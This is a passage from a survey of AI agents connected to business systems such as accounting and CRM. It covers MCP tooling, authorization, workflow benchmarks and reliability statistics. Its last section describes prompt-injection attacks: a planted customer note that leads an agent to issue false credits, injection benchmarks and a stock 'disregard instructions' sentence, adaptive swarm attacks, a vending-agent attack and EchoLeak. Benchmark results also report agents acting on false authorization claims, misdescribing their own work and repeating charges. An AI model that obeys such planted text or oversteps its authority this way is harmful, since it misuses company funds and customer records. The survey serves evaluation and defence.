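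DeltaMCP uses a model trained on more than 2,000 changes to Microsoft's Azure storage API and was tested on five version changes to a different Azure API. It rewrote far fewer tools than AutoMCP, and its code scored higher on a combined measure of whether it compiled, ran and matched the new specification. It used roughly 10.5 to 12.5 megabytes of memory, compared with about 30 for AutoMCP. DeltaMCP's figure can't include the language model, which would need gigabytes, and a difference of 20 megabytes hardly matters on a server. The scores don't measure whether a company's own safeguards survive an update, which was the main reason for updating this way. If a vendor started posting credit notes immediately without changing any field in the specification, a comparison of specifications would find nothing to update.

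### A tool or an agent for each application?

DADL and DeltaMCP both treat an application as a set of operations for an agent to call. In August 2026 Wang and colleagues proposed Agentic Nesting, which instead gives each application its own agent. Their software scans an application's code, data structure and screens, writes files that describe its functions, stores a login for it and tests the result. A coordinating agent then splits the user's request and sends the parts to the application agents in plain language. For the double billing, it would have the accounting agent correct the duplicate and the customer-system agent close the complaint.

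Wang and colleagues argue that tool calls have no memory and are limited to operations defined in advance. An application agent can keep track of its earlier work, explore what the application offers and adapt when it changes. It could also hold the rule that a credit note has to be posted, so the coordinator would not need it. Security is another argument for this design, because the coordinator has no login to any application and only the accounting agent can access the accounts.

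The argument about memory is weaker than it looks, since an ordinary harness already keeps the results of earlier calls in the model's input. Requests in plain language are also harder to check. Code can check a call that specifies invoice 1042, but if the request is to "correct the duplicate", a second model has to work out which invoice that is. Roth and colleagues got mixed results when they had one model describe calls to another in plain language. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that conversations between agents are slower, cost more and vary from run to run. They recommend tools for routine, structured operations and agents for work that is harder to specify. By that rule, credit notes should be issued with a tool.

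Their evidence is three scenarios on two platforms, one with data about energy and computing centres and the other for managing mines. The agents gathered data from both, compared it and wrote reports. Wang and colleagues say this took minutes where an analyst would typically need several hours, but they don't report success rates or the number of runs. The only change the agents made to a company record was to upload a finished report to a knowledge base. The scenarios therefore provide little evidence of how an accounting agent would handle a payment or a posted invoice.

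A design paper without a field trial can still show that the parts fit together and measure overhead that follows from the design itself, as Dunkel does by counting tokens. It can't show how often the system fails in ordinary use, or how much work it takes to maintain after two years of vendor updates. Li and colleagues have stronger evidence here, because eight months in production exposed problems that their small prototypes had not. For example, users sometimes typed only an identifier, such as a server number, which gave the search almost nothing to match. An accounting clerk might do the same by typing only "1042". Rules that linked each style of identifier to a type of object raised the share of searches that found the right tool from 80.8 to over 99 percent.

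### When the screen is the only way in

Some legacy systems have no API that a server could wrap. In their position paper *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2026) argue that agents can now operate the screens of such systems reliably enough to connect them. A script that clicks at a fixed position fails when a "Credit" button moves, but a model can look for it. They accept that this is less efficient than calling an API.

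Their main evidence is WebArena, a test of agents on websites, where the best success rate rose from 8.87 percent in March 2023 to 71.6 percent in January 2026. People score 78.24 percent. These figures show how much screen-driven agents have improved, but they don't measure whether the same agent would do better through a screen or an API. Websites are also a fairly easy case, because the page's code often labels each button and field, while an old desktop program may offer only an image.

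When an agent changes records through a screen, efficiency matters less than the risk of repeating a change or making one it shouldn't. The agent gets no status code, so it has to judge from what appears next whether an action succeeded. If the window freezes after it clicks "Post", it can't tell whether the entry was posted, just as it couldn't after a lost API reply. Some APIs accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the system recognize a repeated request and ignore it, but a button on a screen seldom has anything similar. An agent working through a screen also usually has broader access. The builder of an MCP server can leave out the operation that deletes invoices, but an agent using an employee's login can do whatever that employee can.

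The software vendor may also forbid agents from using its system. Marro and Torr write that terms of service routinely prohibit automated access, and that the law on some kinds of access by agents is unclear. Vendors have a commercial reason to keep their systems closed, since customers who can't easily move their data are less likely to leave. The paper discusses digital platforms in general, so it doesn't show how many accounting or CRM vendors impose such limits. A company would have to check its own contracts, even if it owns the records.

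Other vendors are opening their products to agents on terms they control. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) lists Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma and Linear among the companies whose MCP servers now let a customer manage its employees' access centrally. A vendor that runs its own server decides which operations to include, and can leave out those that would help customers switch to a competitor.

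### What practitioners report

Most of the designs above are described by the people who built them. For *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead interviewed 20 users at eight companies. Nine of the users worked in financial technology and 11 in the internet industry. Most were developers or architects, and four were business analysts. The video interviews lasted 90 to 120 minutes and followed a guide with 31 core questions. Ten people also took part in a second, shorter interview. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team stopped at 20 participants because the later interviews produced no new themes.

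All 20 participants called MCP critical or beneficial to their work, but the researchers had deliberately chosen people who worked with it. The sample leaves out companies that tried MCP and gave it up, as well as most industries. The participants' answers about what went wrong are more informative. Everyone said the hardest part of fixing a fault was finding it, because it could be in the model, the client, the server or the system behind the server. Many still had to write adapters between MCP and the frameworks for building agents, so the reduction from M × N integrations to M + N was smaller in practice than in theory.

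One developer described a sequence of ten tasks in which MCP needed information from the model at the fifth task and might then restart from the first. If the first task creates a credit note, restarting would create a second one.

Permissions were mostly crude. Only 30 percent of teams controlled access to individual API operations, and most of the others had just two levels, administrator and regular user. About 80 percent of the internet practitioners saw agents exceeding their permissions and prompt injection as the main security risks, yet only 20 percent of participants reported active defences such as detecting injected text. The financial companies avoided outside connections and thought they faced almost no risk of leaks and attacks from outside. That seems too confident, because customer complaints are also outside text and reach the agent without any external API.

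The percentages are based on the impressions of only 20 people. For example, 60 percent reported lower monthly costs, but nobody checked the accounts. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur in real companies, but poor evidence of how common they are.

### Whose permissions does the agent use?

An agent can act through its own account, which many users often share, or with the permissions of the person it is working for. If the account is shared, the accounting system can't identify the clerk who requested a credit note. Delegated access gives the agent a token, a temporary credential that represents the clerk, so the system can apply the clerk's own limits and record the clerk's name. This doesn't achieve least privilege, because a clerk who may credit any customer passes that permission to an agent that needs to credit only one.

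Delegation is also hard because a request involves several parties. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* lists the user, the host, one or more clients and servers, the services that issue tokens, and the systems behind the servers. The gateway that Li and colleagues built shows callers only the tools they are permitted to use. But if it attaches a shared credential to the outgoing request, the accounting log will show the gateway's account, and an auditor will need the gateway's records to identify the clerk.

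Early versions of MCP had no standard way to authenticate callers, so each server's developers chose their own. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with later changes. A company can therefore follow the current rules in its own software and still connect to a server that does not.

The standard method now uses OAuth, which lets a user grant one program access to their account in another. Carleton explains that this suits companies badly because every employee has to approve every server separately, the security team can't enforce a common policy, and someone can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. An extension that became stable in June 2026 moves this approval to the company's identity provider, the service that handles employee logins. An administrator approves a server once for a group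 of employees. When one of them logs in, the client gets a signed statement of identity from the provider and exchanges it for a token that the MCP server accepts. Okta was the first provider to support this, and Anthropic has added it to Claude.

The July revision also requires clients to check which token issuer a response came from. A client that deals with many servers also deals with many issuers, and an attacker could exploit confusion between them. The Agentic AI Foundation says the check prevents an entire class of these mix-up attacks.

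All of this works best when a person is present. In August 2026, two of MCP's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), wrote in *The New MCP Roadmap* that authorization was still built around someone approving access in a browser. More and more agents run in the cloud while their user is away, or hand part of a job to other agents that should have narrower powers. The maintainers plan a standard way for servers to recognize such agents, and want to tie tokens to the program that obtained them so that a stolen copy is useless. They want these standards to replace long-lived tokens and API keys that people paste into a configuration, which an agent that clears billing complaints overnight may well rely on today.

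## Simulated companies: benchmarks of business workflows

Researchers count the kinds of failure that Chen and colleagues' interviewees described by giving agents the same jobs many times in a simulated company. A typical test starts from a fresh copy of a business system filled with invented records. The agent gets a request, a written policy, and tools for reading and changing the records. Often a second language model plays the customer and reveals some facts only if the agent asks. A program then compares the final records with the expected ones, as in the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks. It may also search the log for forbidden calls or steps in the wrong order. For the double billing, it could check that invoice 1042 has a posted credit note, that invoice 1041 is unchanged, and that the agent looked up payments before it credited anything.

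Much of this design goes back to τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues published in 2024. It combined a simulated user, a policy and a check of the final database, and measured whether an agent could repeat a success. CRMArena-Pro (2025) added connected business data and tests of whether an agent protects confidential information, but its agents only read records, as Gupta and colleagues point out.

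### Sixteen systems and 555 tasks

In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested agents that also change records. They work at Salesforce, which sells CRM software. Their 555 tasks cover nine areas: retail, customer support, field service, IT service, payments, travel, onboarding, sales and marketing. Some tasks come from five applications that Salesforce developed with practitioners, and the rest come from a public collection of agent workflows.

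They assess four facets of each run. The outcome is the final state of the records and the reply to the user. The trajectory is the agent's calls, with their arguments and order. Policy compliance means making no forbidden call and leaving protected records alone. Operational viability is time and cost, which they report separately. Each task has its own list of checks on the first three facets, and every check c gives 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure:

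```
success = c_1 × c_2 × ... × c_n
```

A run therefore fails if it fails any check, however good the reply sounds. The share of runs that passed every check, called "strict success", ranged from 64.32 to 83.60 percent in the main comparison.

| System | Strict success, first round (percent) | Tasks passed in all three rounds (percent) | Cost of one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6 | 78.2 | $16.12 |
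| Claude Opus 5 | 82.7 | 73.5 | $191.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3 | 73.7 | $106.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.7 | 70.6 | $4.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.7 | $40.62 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3 | 52.4 | $2.14 |

The top eight systems were within three points of each other, but their costs differed by a factor of 40. Claude Opus 5 cost about 34 cents a task and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 3 cents. These figures use list prices without discounts for repeated input, so actual costs could be lower.

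An overall score is also a poor guide to how well a system does any one kind of work. On average, the systems passed 90 percent of the onboarding tasks and 56 percent of the customer-support tasks. Muse Glimmer 30B, an open-weight model that ranked twelfth overall, was the best at customer support.

The most common failure in all sixteen systems was a mismatch between the calls a task required and the calls the agent made. It accounted for 54 to 157 failed tasks per system. The labelling somewhat overstates its share, because runs that failed several checks were assigned to this category first. But a separate analysis that counted every failed check supports this finding. Of the 650 runs that failed despite an acceptable reply, 508 were missing a required call or made it too few times.

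One failure closely resembles the double billing. A simulated customer asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to take a payment of $15.50, send a receipt, award loyalty points and log the transaction, and it did all four correctly. The customer then pressed for timestamps and identifiers that the tools had not returned. The agent wrongly claimed that it had made up its earlier result, and later ran the sequence again. It passed the checks on its calls, their order and its replies. It failed only the check on the final records, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

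Most tasks in the benchmark would have missed it. Of the 555 tasks, 529 include required calls, but only 200 check any record at the end. "Strict" therefore mostly means that the agent made the expected calls and gave an acceptable reply.

Checking only the final records has a limitation too, because it misses attempts that the system blocked. In another task, a user asked to move an appointment that belonged to a different customer and claimed to have authorization. Thirteen of the sixteen AI systems tried to cancel the existing appointment. The simulated system refused every attempt, so the records stayed correct, and in 12 of the 13 runs the reply passed too. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not try to cancel it. A company would want to know about such attempts, since its own system might not refuse them.

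On the 165 tasks with prohibitions, the systems complied with them in 91.2 percent of runs but completed the whole task in only 66.8 percent. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the highest compliance rate, at 95.2 percent, but ranked fourteenth overall. It also made the fewest calls per task, so its compliance may be partly a result of doing less.

### Finding the file and delivering the result

Missing steps were also the main problem in a smaller study of office work. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, extends an earlier simulated software firm called TheAgentCompany, where the best agent, using Claude 3.5, fully completed 24 percent of 175 tasks. Milsom added a CRM program and fictional client data, and wrote 12 tasks for a wealth manager's assistant after interviewing a product manager at a financial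 technology company. One task is to calculate capital gains from a client's trades, and another is to check whether someone's savings cover six months of expenses and post the answer in the company chat.

Milsom concludes that arithmetic limited the agents less than finding the right files, using the right folders and delivering the result. The scoring makes that conclusion somewhat more likely. In a task to work out a client's net worth, an agent earns one point for reading the inputs, one for the correct total, and two for saving a single line in the right place and format. An agent that calculates correctly but saves the answer under the wrong name loses half the marks. That may be fair in an office, where colleagues need to find the file to use the answer.

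Each task came in a brief version and one that spelled out the file paths and required layout. Agents generally completed more tasks with the detailed instructions, while cost and number of steps changed only modestly. Companies could easily write their instructions this way, although the study has only 12 pairs of tasks and mainly tests one agent setup.

### Do agents foresee what a write sets off?

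Gupta and colleagues designed *World of Workflows* to test agents on the hidden side effects of their calls. Its ServiceNow installation has business rules and 55 active workflows, which are longer automated processes. The 234 tasks test whether models can predict the effects of a call, recognize a broken rule, and complete a job without breaking one.

For the jobs, the agents received a goal and a constraint, such as a limit of three active incidents per person. They saw either the tools' ordinary replies alone or those replies plus a log of every database change.

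| Percent of 50 tasks | Goal reached, replies only | Goal reached within the rules, replies only | Goal reached, with log | Goal reached within the rules, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 2 | 32 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 6 | 42 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 4 | 58 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 8 | 36 | 14 |

Every model did better with the log, but even then none followed the rules in more than 30 percent of tasks. The agents lost track of records that had changed several times, and generally didn't try to reverse violations. Some tasks were impossible under the constraints, and although the prompt told the agents to report these, none correctly identified one.

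Models also struggled to recognize violations after the fact. Given recordings of 50 runs, they had to name the broken constraint and the action that broke it. They succeeded 4 to 6 percent of the time from the replies alone, and 24 to 42 percent with the log.

To test foresight directly, the researchers gave models one to five tool calls and asked them to list every resulting change, including the table, the field, and the old and new values. The score is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of distinct changes that were predicted, real, or both. If a call causes ten changes and a model lists five, three of them correctly, it scores 3/12, or 25 percent. GPT-5.1 averaged 18 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each averaged 22 percent.

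Low scores were partly unavoidable because the models received the table structures and some examples, but not the rules that cause the changes. Providing those rules had greatly improved predictions in Nair and colleagues' tests. The scores therefore give a fair picture of an agent that knows only a company's tools, but are less informative about one that can look up the rules first.

Some errors were unrelated to hidden rules. When asked to infer a tool call from the changes it caused, the models named the right tool about 80 percent of the time but got the whole call right only 18 to 28 percent of the time. They often gave a username where the system needed its internal identifier, an error that an accounting system would probably catch.

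### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A clerk who handles billing complaints correctly four times out of five would not keep the job for long. Average success hides this problem, so τ-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k repeated attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent and the agent succeeds on a task with probability ρ, then

```
pass^k = ρ^k
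```

and the figure for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task. Another always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60 percent of the time on the rest. Both average 80 percent, but over eight attempts they differ widely:

```
First agent:   0.8^8            ≈ 0.17
Second agent:  (1^8 + 0.6^8)/2  ≈ 0.51
```

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, or 1 − (1 − ρ)^k for a single task. It is better suited to work such as mathematics, where someone can discard the failed attempts, than to changes to live records.

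*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured both by running 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks. This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who described Alibaba's gateway, and most of its members work at Microsoft or interned there. The tasks run in a sandbox called Thinkingbox and cover retail, hotel booking, car insurance, IT support at an online bank, and staff support at a consulting firm. The agents reach the tools through MCP, and a program compares the final database with a single correct version. In 30 tasks, a language model also judges the final reply.

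| Percent | Average success | Tasks solved at least once in 20 runs | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 91.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 86.8 | 16.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 71.0 | 45.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 93.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 89.4 | 7.5 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but the number of tasks solved on every attempt was nearly twice as high for Opus. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ even more in consistency. Astra either always succeeded or always failed on three-quarters of the tasks, while Kimi did so on only a fifth. Most of the 147 tasks that Astra always failed were possible, since Kimi solved at least 116 of them at least once.

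Consistent failure is easier for a company to manage than intermittent failure. If an agent never gets partly paid invoices right, a few trial runs will show this, and the company can send those invoices to a person. If the agent gets them right most of the time, someone has to check every one.

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models. In 81 percent, the agent had changed something and ended the conversation normally, so a manager who read only the closing messages would have missed most of the failures. In 43 percent, the database contained an extra change that the task did not call for.

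Models can also be trained in the sandbox. After reinforcement learning on other tasks in Thinkingbox, Qwen3.8-27B's average score rose from 51.7 to 60.8 percent, above GPT-6 Astra's. This is encouraging for a company that can build a good copy of its own systems, but it also means that a high score may reflect practice in this particular sandbox.

### How many tasks and how many repeats?

Testing an agent on more tasks and repeating the same tasks answer different questions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the mathematics. Both also worked on Thinkingbox. Suppose a benchmark has M tasks drawn independently from some larger population, and the agent attempts each one N times. Let ρ be its true success rate on a task, and τ² the variance of ρ between tasks. The variance of the measured average is then

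```
Var = ( τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / N ) / M
```

where E means the average over the population of tasks. Repeats shrink only the second term. However many there are, uncertainty about tasks outside the benchmark remains, and only more tasks can reduce it.

For the agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60 percent of the time on the rest, τ² is 0.04 and E[ρ(1 − ρ)] is 0.12. The formula then gives the number of tasks needed to know its average to within 3 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence:

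| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 683 | 683 |
| 8 | 235 | 1,880 |
| 20 | 197 | 3,940 |

If new tasks take little effort to write, running each one once is the most efficient way to measure an average. The Thinkingbox results support this, since the standard error of Claude Opus 5's average is 1.9 points after 20 runs of every task and would have been about 2.1 after a single run of each.

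But single runs cannot distinguish this agent from one that succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task. That requires running each task repeatedly, at least k times for the usual unbiased estimate of pass^k. If an agent succeeds in c of N runs of a task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all N runs. With 16 successes in 20 runs, the estimate of pass^8 is about 10 percent. Raising 16/20 to the eighth power gives 17 percent, and this simpler method is too high on average. Li and colleagues use it anyway, because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes, and so can't separate the weaker models.

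Showing that an agent is reliable at one particular job takes far more runs. An agent with a true success rate of 86 percent would still succeed in 20 runs in a row about 5 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent handles the double billing correctly at least 99 percent of the time, a company would need about 300 runs without a failure. Those runs would also have to resemble the complaints the company actually receives because, as Milletarì and Kundu note, more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

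By these standards, the evidence for several published differences is weak. Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Opus 5 by five tasks in the first round of CRM-Agent-Bench. Banerjee and colleagues put the difference at 0.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.5 to +4.3. Flash also won the next two rounds, which makes its lead on those 555 tasks more convincing but is little evidence that it would lead on others. The 50 jobs in *World of Workflows* are variations on ten templates, so they are not independent, and a score of 4 percent means two jobs. The gap between reaching a goal and staying within the rules is too large for chance to explain, but the ranking of the four models is much less certain.

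### How lifelike are the companies?

The simulated companies are very small. Thinkingbox's car insurer has 72 database rows in 14 tables, and its largest company has 231 rows. The agents choose from 27 to 38 tools, whereas Alibaba's catalogue has thousands, and the policies are at most 3,684 words long. A real customer list contains old addresses, near-duplicates and notes that only one employee understands. Li and colleagues say they started from confidential cases in real companies and kept the relations between the records when they replaced the contents. They don't claim that the tasks represent business work in general.

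Messier records would probably lower the scores, but the test settings may already have lowered them. Thinkingbox ran the models at medium reasoning effort and usually limited each output to 4,096 tokens for models accessed through Azure. CRM-Agent-Bench used low reasoning effort and a fixed harness that showed the agent one group of tools per turn. A company that tuned its harness to one job might get better results with the same model.

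Simulated users are a harder problem. Thinkingbox's user always cooperates, never changes its goal and is not designed to misremember details. Real customers sometimes refuse to cooperate, change their goals or get details wrong. The model playing the user can also invent facts. In one early CRM-Agent-Bench run, the user supplied a PIN that appeared nowhere in the task, and the agent tried it 18 times, although it had already found the order status the user wanted.

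Both teams measured how much this matters. Li and colleagues had two models check 19,390 of the simulated user's messages, and the models flagged 6.3 percent as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim that could affect the task. Two people who reviewed a sample confirmed only about half of these flags, so many seem to have been false alarms. The rate varied by agent, from 0.4 percent in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9 percent with GPT-5.2. An agent that asks for details the user doesn't have may be more likely to receive an invented answer, which could distort comparisons between models.

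Banerjee and colleagues replaced the simulated user with a different model and ran six agents again. Average success changed by at most two points. Between 7 and 14 percent of individual verdicts flipped, but 5 to 10 percent flipped even between runs with the same user model. The choice of user model seems to have little effect on the averages. Both models played an equally cooperative customer, though, so the experiment didn't test how agents cope with an angry or confused one.

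Tests also need a clear right answer, which business rules don't always provide. Thinkingbox removed tasks with several defensible outcomes. This makes the scoring fair but leaves out cases where an agent would need judgement or should ask a manager. In CRM-Agent-Bench, one agent failed because it searched for compatible products when the check required incompatible ones, even though its reply passed. It isn't clear that a customer would have been worse off.

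Language models that grade replies cause fewer errors than one might expect, mainly because these benchmarks leave them little to decide. The grader in CRM-Agent-Bench receives only the user's instruction, the criteria and the agent's messages, and it can't overrule the programs that check calls and records. Three people rated 108 of its decisions, with two people rating each one. The two raters agreed on 96 decisions, and the grader matched them on 92 of these and was too strict on the other four. In Thinkingbox, 477 of the 507 tasks have no such grader, so an agent can correct the records, tell the customer something false and still pass.

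Programs that check records miss any problem their developers didn't think to list. In a blind audit of 16 selected runs, Banerjee and colleagues found two that had passed the automatic checks but were unacceptable in business terms. One was an artificial test that included an unrequested $1 transfer between accounts that the task didn't check. In the other, a customer who had already paid $55 twice asked only for a receipt, and the agent charged the $55 again.

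## Staged attacks and disclosed vulnerabilities

The simulated customers in these benchmarks sometimes get facts wrong, but none of them tries to steal. Suppose the customer with invoices 1041 and 1042 does try. The company's website lets customers edit a delivery note in their own record, and this customer adds a sentence, addressed to any software that reads it, saying that head office has approved a credit for every invoice this year. When the agent opens the record to investigate the complaint, the note enters the model's input along with the invoices and the clerk's request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists database records, web pages and emails as places where such instructions can arrive.

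If the model follows the note, it writes ordinary calls to create credit notes, and the agent sends them with its usual credential. The customer needs no password, and the log records the calls as coming from an authorized agent.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe the problem formally. Let I be the instructions from the developer and user, D_T the data that the tools generate themselves (such as invoice numbers), and D_U the text that outsiders can write. The attacker adds D_A to D_U. In the usual attack, the model behaves almost as if the added text were part of its instructions:

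```
LLM( I, (D_T, D_U + D_A) )  ≈  LLM( I + D_A, (D_T, D_U) )
```

Choi and colleagues also demonstrate a variant, which they call agent data injection, where the model mistakes the added text for trusted data:

```
LLM( I, (D_T, D_U + D_A) )  ≈  LLM( I, (D_T + D_A, D_U) )
```

Such a note would imitate the layout of the accounting system's own records and falsely show that the customer had paid both invoices, without containing any instruction. The agent would still be doing what the clerk asked, but it would refund money the company never received.

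### Two early test sets

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacks to make 1,054 test cases. Each request leads the agent to read text that an outsider could have written, such as a product review, and the attack is planted in that text. Thirty of the attacks tell the agent to take a harmful action, such as a bank transfer, and the other 32 try to make it send private data to the attacker. Each run starts with the planted text already in the model's input, and the researchers check whether the agent then makes the harmful calls.

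GPT-4, prompted in the ReAct format, carried out 23.6 percent of the attacks. This rose to 47.0 percent when a stock sentence told the model to disregard its earlier instructions. A GPT-4 fine-tuned for function calling carried out only 6.6 percent without the sentence and 7.1 percent with it. The sentence lowered Claude 2's rate from 11.4 to 3.4 percent, perhaps because such a crude command made the attack easier to recognize.

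In InjecAgent, the agent has only to react to one poisoned result. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, had agents carry out whole tasks in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank. They paired every user task with every attack in the same setting, so 97 tasks gave 40×6 + 21×5 + 20×7 + 16×9 = 629 security cases. A program then checks the simulated records for three measures:

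- the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks
- the share of security cases in which it completes the task with no harmful side effects
- the share in which the attacker's goal is met

A low attack success rate means little unless the agent can also complete its tasks, since an agent that does nothing is safe from attack. The models of the time completed less than 66 percent of the tasks without an attack. The researchers' strongest single attack text succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7 percent of the time when it used the right names for the user and the model, and about half as often when it got either name wrong.

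One simple defence reduced the attacks' success rate to 7.5 percent. GPT-4o had to choose the tools it needed before it read any outside text, and lost access to the rest. This worked because many user tasks only required reading data, while the attacks required writing it. In 17 percent of cases, however, the tools for the task were also enough for the attack. The double billing is one such case, because the clerk's request and the planted note both require the credit-note tool.

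### Attackers who try again

Fixed attack texts soon go out of date. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two prompt-based defences, one that marks trusted text with special symbols and one that repeats the user's request after the outside text. An automated search that kept revising its attacks beat both more than 95 percent of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for a range of defences on a four-billion-parameter model. The highest success rate averaged 21.7 percent with fixed attacks and 41.8 percent with adaptive ones.

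People can also adapt attacks themselves. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

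Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, advantages an angry customer normally would not have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. Gray Swan repeated the contest through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and has added a bounty for attacks on the agent software that companies run.

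Newer models resist these attacks much better. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model and several defending models against each other. The attacker is rewarded when an injection works, and a defender is rewarded when it resists and still completes its task. GPT-5.6, trained on the resulting attacks, resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 contest, and the attacking model, GPT-Red, succeeded against it less than 4 percent of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections has since risen from 96.23 to 99.79 percent of attempts. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. But *INFUSE* (2026), which covered a wider range of models, including older and smaller ones, found that 19.6 percent of attacked runs ended with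 the agent compromised.

An attacker needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Even at a failure rate of 0.21 percent per attempt, that probability would be 1 − 0.9979^320, or about 49 percent, over 320 independent attempts.

Some situations are much easier to exploit than others, so the outcomes of repeated attacks are not independent. According to figures VentureBeat reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, 17.8 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th when the model worked through a graphical interface. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 percent. If attempts were independent, the rate without those safeguards would have passed 99 percent within 24 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. A company therefore needs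 the attack success rate for the kind of work its own agent does, over as many attempts as an attacker could make.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of persistence at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In each of 100 scenarios, a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to its task, with the right arguments. The agents shared notes, saw which attempts had come closest, and could make up to 320 attempts between them. The strongest attacker was Gemini 4 Argon.

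| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted for 150 attempts (percent) | Scenarios resisted for all 320 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

The last three are open-weight models, which a company might choose to keep its accounts on its own servers. On this evidence, the company should not let these models read customers' text and write to the ledger without other protection.

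Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals for the attackers, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring task. They wanted to test whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognizes danger. A model might resist more often if the planted text asked for something plainly malicious, but in accounting a harmful request can look ordinary, such as one for a credit note of 1,240 euros. The researchers also turned off Google's safeguards outside the model. In a smaller test with those safeguards on, their method still succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

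An outside attacker who files complaints gets far less feedback than the swarm did, and 320 strange complaints would probably attract attention. But the attacker can test complaints on a copy of a similar agent and send the company only the one that works.

### Attacks on working products

In a test staged by OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that runs a vending business in the company's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then got the live agent to cut an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item costing over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. Its messages included false details that made them appear to come from a trusted administrator. Of these cases, this is the closest to the planted note,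 because the agent changed prices and orders that it was authorised to change.

Agents can also leak data. In a case known as EchoLeak, researchers showed in June 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's work email, send data to an outsider. The user did not have to click anything, but Copilot retrieved the email only while the user was asking it for something. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, found no documented harm to any customer and class the case as a demonstrated weakness. Only 5 of the 285 disclosures and research demonstrations in their registry involved harm to a real party. Researchers usually look for flaws before criminals use them, so this low figure doesn't measure how dangerous the flaws were.

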